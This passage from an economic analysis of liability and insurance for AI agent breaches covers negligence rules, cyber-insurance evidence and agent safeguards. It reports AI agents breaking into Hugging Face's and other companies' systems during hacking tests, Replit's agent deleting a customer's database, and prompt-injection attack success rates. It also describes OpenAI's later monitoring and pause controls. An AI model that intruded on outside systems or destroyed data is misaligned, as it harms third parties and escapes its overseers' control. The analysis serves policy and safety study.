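Under a negligence rule, each company can avoid paying for the other's carelessness by taking proper care itself. Suppose a court expects both precautions and no contract limits what either company owes. If the travel company is careful and the developer is not, the developer pays for the whole of any breach, an expected $100,000 a year, so it will spend $10,000 to avoid that. The travel company will then bear the loss from any breach that still happens. Its expected loss is $100,000 if it is careless and $50,000 if it is careful, so it spends the $30,000. The total is $90,000, made up of $40,000 for the two precautions and $50,000 in expected breach losses.

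If both companies are careless, the court has to divide the loss between them. Shavell shows that the shares do not affect behaviour in this model, because each company does better by taking care and leaving the other solely at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that already divides fault between AI developers and deployers, but only for discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, not for data breaches.

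To apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what each precaution costs, how well it works and whether the company took it. Shavell also argues that the rule can discourage safety research, because a company that looks into a possible improvement may create evidence that it could have made one. Strict liability avoids this disincentive.

The rule also fails if the contract cap covers negligence. With the $60,000 cap, a negligent developer expects to pay only 2% × $60,000 = $1,200 a year, so it again takes no precautions.

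### Assumptions behind these results

Like *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the calculations above assume that the parties care only about average costs, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that it does not matter who ends up richer. In practice, lawsuits are expensive, which makes liability a less attractive way to encourage care. An uninsured travel company that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss may also take more care than average costs suggest.

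The most questionable assumption is that the developer loses nothing from a breach except its payment under the contract. The developer needs about $1 million at stake before it will act, but not all of that has to be legal liability. With a $60,000 cap, it would act if each breach cost it another $940,000 in profits from customers who left. A developer named in the news after every leak may well lose that much, while one that can settle quietly may lose almost nothing.

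The results also depend on how the two precautions work together. If better training alone cut the chance of a breach to 1%, and restricting access reduced it no further, it would be cheapest for the developer to act alone, at a total cost of $60,000, and Calabresi's principle would give the right answer.

### Customers who cannot judge safety

A buyer who understands the risk compares full prices, meaning the fee plus the losses it expects to bear. For a careful travel company, an agent without the developer's precaution has a full price of $60,000 + $98,800 = $158,800. An agent with the precaution has a higher fee but a full price of only $70,000 + $49,400 = $119,400. Informed buyers would choose the agent with the precaution, and competition would force developers to be careful even if the law never made them pay for losses.

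If buyers cannot tell which of the two agents is safer, the careful developer loses sales because its agent costs $70,000 and the other costs $60,000. It also loses sales if buyers know about the precaution but underestimate its effect. A customer who thinks the precaution lowers the yearly chance of a breach by a tenth of a percentage point, instead of a whole point, will pay only about $5,000 for it, which is less than the $10,000 difference in price.

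Such customers may also accept low liability caps too readily, since they see little value in protection against a breach they do not expect. Shavell argues that courts could help these customers by overriding some disclaimers. But courts would have to distinguish them from customers who knew the risk and preferred a lower price.

He expects business customers to judge risk better than consumers do, because they buy often and in quantity, and calculate more carefully. That supports letting companies negotiate their own liability caps. The argument is less convincing for AI agents, because deployers rarely see internal safety results, and experience with last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's.

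### Harm to people outside the contract

The calculations so far assume that the two companies together pay the full $5 million. Suppose $2 million of that is harm to passengers who cannot recover anything, perhaps because they suffered only distress or could not prove their loss. The companies would then pay only $3 million. If the developer has taken its precaution and the $60,000 cap applies, the travel company's precaution saves it 1% × $2.94 million = $29,400, slightly less than the $30,000 it costs.

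Bargaining between the companies would not solve this. Their combined cost is now $70,000 whether the developer acts alone or both act, so neither would gain by paying the other for the second precaution. That precaution would save the passengers $20,000 a year on average, but they are not part of the negotiation, and 100,000 people could hardly organise to pay for it.

When an agent breaks into the systems of a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim pays the developer no fee that could cover more care. The two also can't strike Coase's bargain in advance, because neither knows whose systems an agent might enter. Apart from its reputation and its own costs, the developer has only the law as a reason to protect such victims.

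For these cases, Shavell also considers how often to do something dangerous at all. Suppose a test of an agent's hacking skills carries a 1% chance of a $5 million break-in even after every reasonable precaution, and is worth $30,000 to the developer. The expected harm is $50,000, so it would be better not to run the test. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing for the break-in, so it runs the test anyway. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50,000 and would cancel the test or look for a safer way to run it.

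## Evidence on whether developers build safer agents or pass on the risk

In theory, a developer whose liability is capped at a year's fees will take an expensive precaution only if customers will pay for it or a breach would badly hurt its reputation. Testing this directly would require records of many breaches caused by agents, and few are public. But researchers have studied two decades of breaches caused by human intruders and careless employees, which fall under much the same laws and insurance policies.

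### Notification laws and identity theft

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed their own over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that already had a law with those that did not, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

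They also cite an estimate that corporate breaches caused up to 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known. At that share, the laws would have prevented about 2% of all identity theft (0.35 × 6.1%). The true effect may be larger, since people who receive a letter about a breach are probably more likely to report a theft.

Notification can reduce theft because people who get a letter watch their accounts, or because companies improve their security to avoid sending letters. Only better security makes breaches rarer, and it is unclear from the overall figure how much of the reduction came from this. Most of the pressure to improve security also wouldn't reach an agent's developer, because the travel company's customers would get a letter from the travel company, which usually need not name the model's supplier.

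The company that sends the breach notification letters may not face much pressure either. Romanosky (2016) analysed more than 12,000 incidents in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* and estimated the typical cost at less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. IBM's average of $4.99 million is much higher, partly because a few very expensive breaches raise the average and partly because IBM leaves out very small ones.

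Companies can also reduce their legal risk without preventing breaches. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) studied more than 230 federal lawsuits in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* and found that the odds of a lawsuit were six times lower when the company had offered victims free credit monitoring. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the companies, but credit monitoring is cheap to try.

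### Did cyber insurers make their customers safer?

For years, insurers gave customers little reason to improve their security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies filed with state regulators and found that a customer's assets or revenue affected the price more than its security did. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) concluded that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into their contracts and offered discounts too small to matter much. These premiums were close to the flat premium that removed the travel company's reason to take care.

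Around 2020, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, led cyber insurers to raise their prices and begin turning away applicants that lacked multi-factor authentication or secure backups. According to the rating agency Fitch, the share of premiums that American insurers paid out on standalone cyber policies fell from about 73% in 2020 to about 43% in 2022.

That could mean the new requirements worked, but higher prices could explain it just as well. If an insurer doubles its premiums and its customers' losses stay the same, the ratio of losses to premiums falls from 73% to 36.5%. Prices for American customers did roughly double in late 2021.

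The broker Marsh McLennan (2023) provides better evidence, having matched customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that automatically locked down their computers' settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, while those using multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely. Companies that take these precautions probably differ in other ways too, so the figures may overstate the benefit.

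*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows that simple comparisons can also make security spending look harmful, because attractive targets spend more and are attacked more. Studies that adjust for this find that security helps. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that these precautions work, but much less evidence that companies took them because of their insurers.

Insurance can also make a loss bigger. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined 481 ransomware attacks in the Netherlands. Insured victims were no more likely to pay the ransom, but when they did, they paid about 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims. Victims with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay, which supports the insurers' decision to ask for backups.

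### Investigations that leave no report

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that the way insurers handle claims hinders them from learning what causes breaches, even though they see many of them. The study drew on interviews with 69 experts and checked the results in a workshop. Insurers send most investigations to a small number of firms and appoint lawyers to direct them. The lawyers often advise the investigators not to write down recommended fixes or produce a formal report.

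*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why lawyers may not want a written report after a breach. Material that a lawyer commissions in preparation for a lawsuit is often protected from disclosure, but the protection can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give claimants a security firm's report on its 2019 breach. Companies avoid this risk if no report is written. The paper's interviews are good evidence of how lawyers work, but they can't show how many later breaches a written report would have prevented.

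The same habit would do more damage after a breach caused by an agent. The agent's log may be the only place investigators can find the cause, and the vendor can't correct a fault it never hears about. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Unless the law protected the report, customers would probably resist, since it could help whoever sues them.

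After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers investigate. This is not yet normal practice in the industry. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework that favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

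### When insurance can work as regulation

Trout proposes a two-step test of whether insurance will reduce harm. The first step is to ask what makes uninsured companies careless, because insurers can only correct a problem that exists. A company may, for instance, be too poor to pay for the harm it causes, or expect a government rescue. The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct that problem, which depends on the kind of risk and customer and on how the insurance market is organised.

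Trout sees many problems at frontier AI developers that an insurer could correct. The developers are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive upfront and also helps competitors. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of them all, so the company responsible would bear only part of the harm. Many developers are also young companies with overconfident founders.

Trout is less hopeful about the second step and thinks insurers are unlikely to fix these problems unless governments intervene. He prefers a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A single insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. The law would also bar pure "captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive leaves the risk with that company. The Financial Times reported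 in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive.

The main sceptics are Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), who in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* point to insurers that failed to coordinate, underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and secrecy to avoid liability. Competition helps explain these failures, because an insurer that pays to discover a safer practice cannot stop its rivals' customers from adopting it, and one that insists on a burdensome precaution may lose the customer.

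The history of cyber insurance mostly supports the sceptics, but it involves many insurers competing for business, which Trout wants to avoid for catastrophes. Whether a government could set up a monopoly insurer and make it do its job is still disputed, with little evidence either way. Trout works for an AI insurer, although he states that it did not fund the research.

Even if he is right, his proposal would do little about ordinary leaks. He sees the least potential for insurance where losses are small or fall on a product's own buyers, because buyers can punish the seller themselves. That assumes buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and deployers often cannot. His argument applies best to victims that never bought the product, such as Hugging Face.

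### Who gets sued

RAND's study of AI insurance, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, is the best available count of AI lawsuits and incidents. In the figures Hinton reports, only 99 of the 249 lawsuits concerned how people used the models or what the models produced, and the rest were disputes over intellectual property and training. Of the 713 incidents, 114 involved harms other than misinformation and deepfakes.

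Developers are therefore the usual defendants. Deployers "barely register in the data yet", according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Most of the likely reasons have little to do with whether deployers are at fault.

Copyright owners have a strong case because American law lets many of them claim a fixed sum for each work without proving a loss, and the developers they sue are rich. A deployer that wants to sue its vendor may have to use private arbitration, and a low liability cap can make the claim not worth the legal fees. Customers whose data leaked would probably file an ordinary data-breach lawsuit, perhaps without knowing that an agent was involved. Insurers would record the claim as cyber, a problem that Hinton reports Allianz has now set up a centre to work on.

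Incident databases have similar gaps, and RAND warns that the incidents in them are not fully confirmed. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026 and used a separate category for AI systems acting on accounts, infrastructure or money. Its editors could include only incidents that someone had made public.

One of the few well-known cases against a deployer concerned advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave on bereavement fares. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) puts the airline's direct loss at $482, plus legal costs. A $482 loss is too small to make a company redesign a product. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books in its training data, which gives developers a reason to check where their data comes from. No court award has yet given them a comparable reason to stop agents from leaking records.

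### Safeguards in agent products

Agents have nevertheless become safer in some respects. The reasons are hard to establish because companies seldom explain a design change in full, and a company that expects lawsuits has good reason not to mention them. The best clues are what the company said at the time and what happened shortly before the change.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask permission before changing files or running most commands. In *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), Anthropic explained that people who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve. It added a sandbox, a closed area in which the agent can work without asking, and this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Customers had wanted fewer prompts, and Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were protection against prompt injection and fewer interruptions.

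Anthropic first released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to only 1,000 customers, citing the remaining risk found in its own testing. In August 2025 it reported that attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards included separate permission for each website and confirmation before the agent made a purchase or shared personal data.

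Companies have tended to narrow agents' access after a public embarrassment. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced that test and live databases would be separated automatically. Railway added a delay to deletions after PocketOS lost its data. In both cases a customer had complained publicly and the story had spread widely, but no lawsuit seems to have been reported, so customer demand and reputation are the most plausible causes. Both fixes were also software changes that cost little per customer, and a low liability cap discourages such precautions least.

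Regulation more clearly influences whether developers provide activity logs, though mostly through what it requires of their customers. Microsoft provides records of its AI products' activity in Purview, which it sells to companies that have to satisfy regulators and courts. A deployer in Europe needs such records because the GDPR requires it to prove that its security was adequate. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only in high-risk systems, which would not normally include a travel company's support agent. Microsoft also sells a separate product, Agent 365, for tracking and restricting agents, so customers can pay extra to supervise the agents they have bought.

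Spending limits are the best example of liability shaping a design. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, under which a user signs a digital authorisation stating what an agent may buy and at what price. One reason Google gave was the need to determine who is accountable for a fraudulent or incorrect purchase. Payment companies had to consider that question because American law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and the card networks' rules divide most of the rest between banks and merchants. No similar rule determines who pays when an agent discloses personal data, for example by emailing someone's passport to a stranger.

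The signed authorisation also protects the companies. If an agent makes a foolish purchase within the limit, they have proof that the user allowed it.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, accepting that this would come "at the cost of research velocity", as OpenAI put it. It paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By late August, OpenAI had announced several longer-term changes:

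- stronger isolation, so that one compromised system does not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal systems
- monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- automatic alerts to staff, who must pause the activity after the most serious ones unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes
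- training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents

These precautions reduce the danger to outsiders whether or not customers act. OpenAI attributes them to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise links a pause in some work to the company's assessment of Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI's August statement does not mention liability or insurance.

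That silence is weak evidence, because lawyers are unlikely to advise a company to announce that it fears being sued. The dates are more useful, because California's lawsuit, the first by a state over the attacks, came almost three months after the August statement and so cannot have caused these changes. The prospect of legal action might have contributed, since 15 states had already written to OpenAI in August. Publicity was also intense by then. ITPro reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had demanded "radical transparency".

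OpenAI also reported that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the hacking exercises with the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT. It had built these protections for its customers but had not applied them to internal tests, where the people at risk were strangers. This suggests that OpenAI previously had less incentive to protect strangers than customers.

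Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a test of what a model can do has to remove some restrictions to avoid measuring them instead. But watching the agents and alerting staff would have affected the results much less, and OpenAI did not do that either. The pattern fits what economic theory predicts when the potential victims pay the developer nothing, though this is only one incident.

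Legal pressure may matter more from now on. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which will lead to disputes over who pays.

### Making the customer the supervisor

Alongside these safeguards, developers have been writing terms that make customers responsible for monitoring their agents, as OpenAI's terms for its personal agents do. Customers must do this without seeing how the developer trained the model, a difficulty that Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* also describes.

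Safeguards, unlike transfers of risk, generally protect customers even if they do nothing. For example, Railway's delay on deletions protects customers who have never heard of it. A warning to check the agent's work doesn't protect customers who ignore it, but the vendor can cite it in its defense after a breach. Elish (2019) calls a person in the customer's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a system they had little control over.

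Approval prompts can make an agent safer or pass the risk to the user, depending on how well the vendor designs them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how real users responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers' users and settings differed, so design may not account for the whole gap. Still, people do not ignore every warning, and a vendor can test whether they read its own.

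Suppose the travel company's agent sends 2,000 emails a day and the vendor's terms require an employee to review them all. At 20 seconds each, that is 11 hours of work a day, so the employee will soon approve them without reading. If the software instead held back only emails with attachments or more than one customer's records, the employee might have 20 to check, including the passport email, which would take about seven minutes in total. The vendor can say that a person was in charge either way, but the employee has a realistic chance of stopping the leak only if the software filters the emails first.
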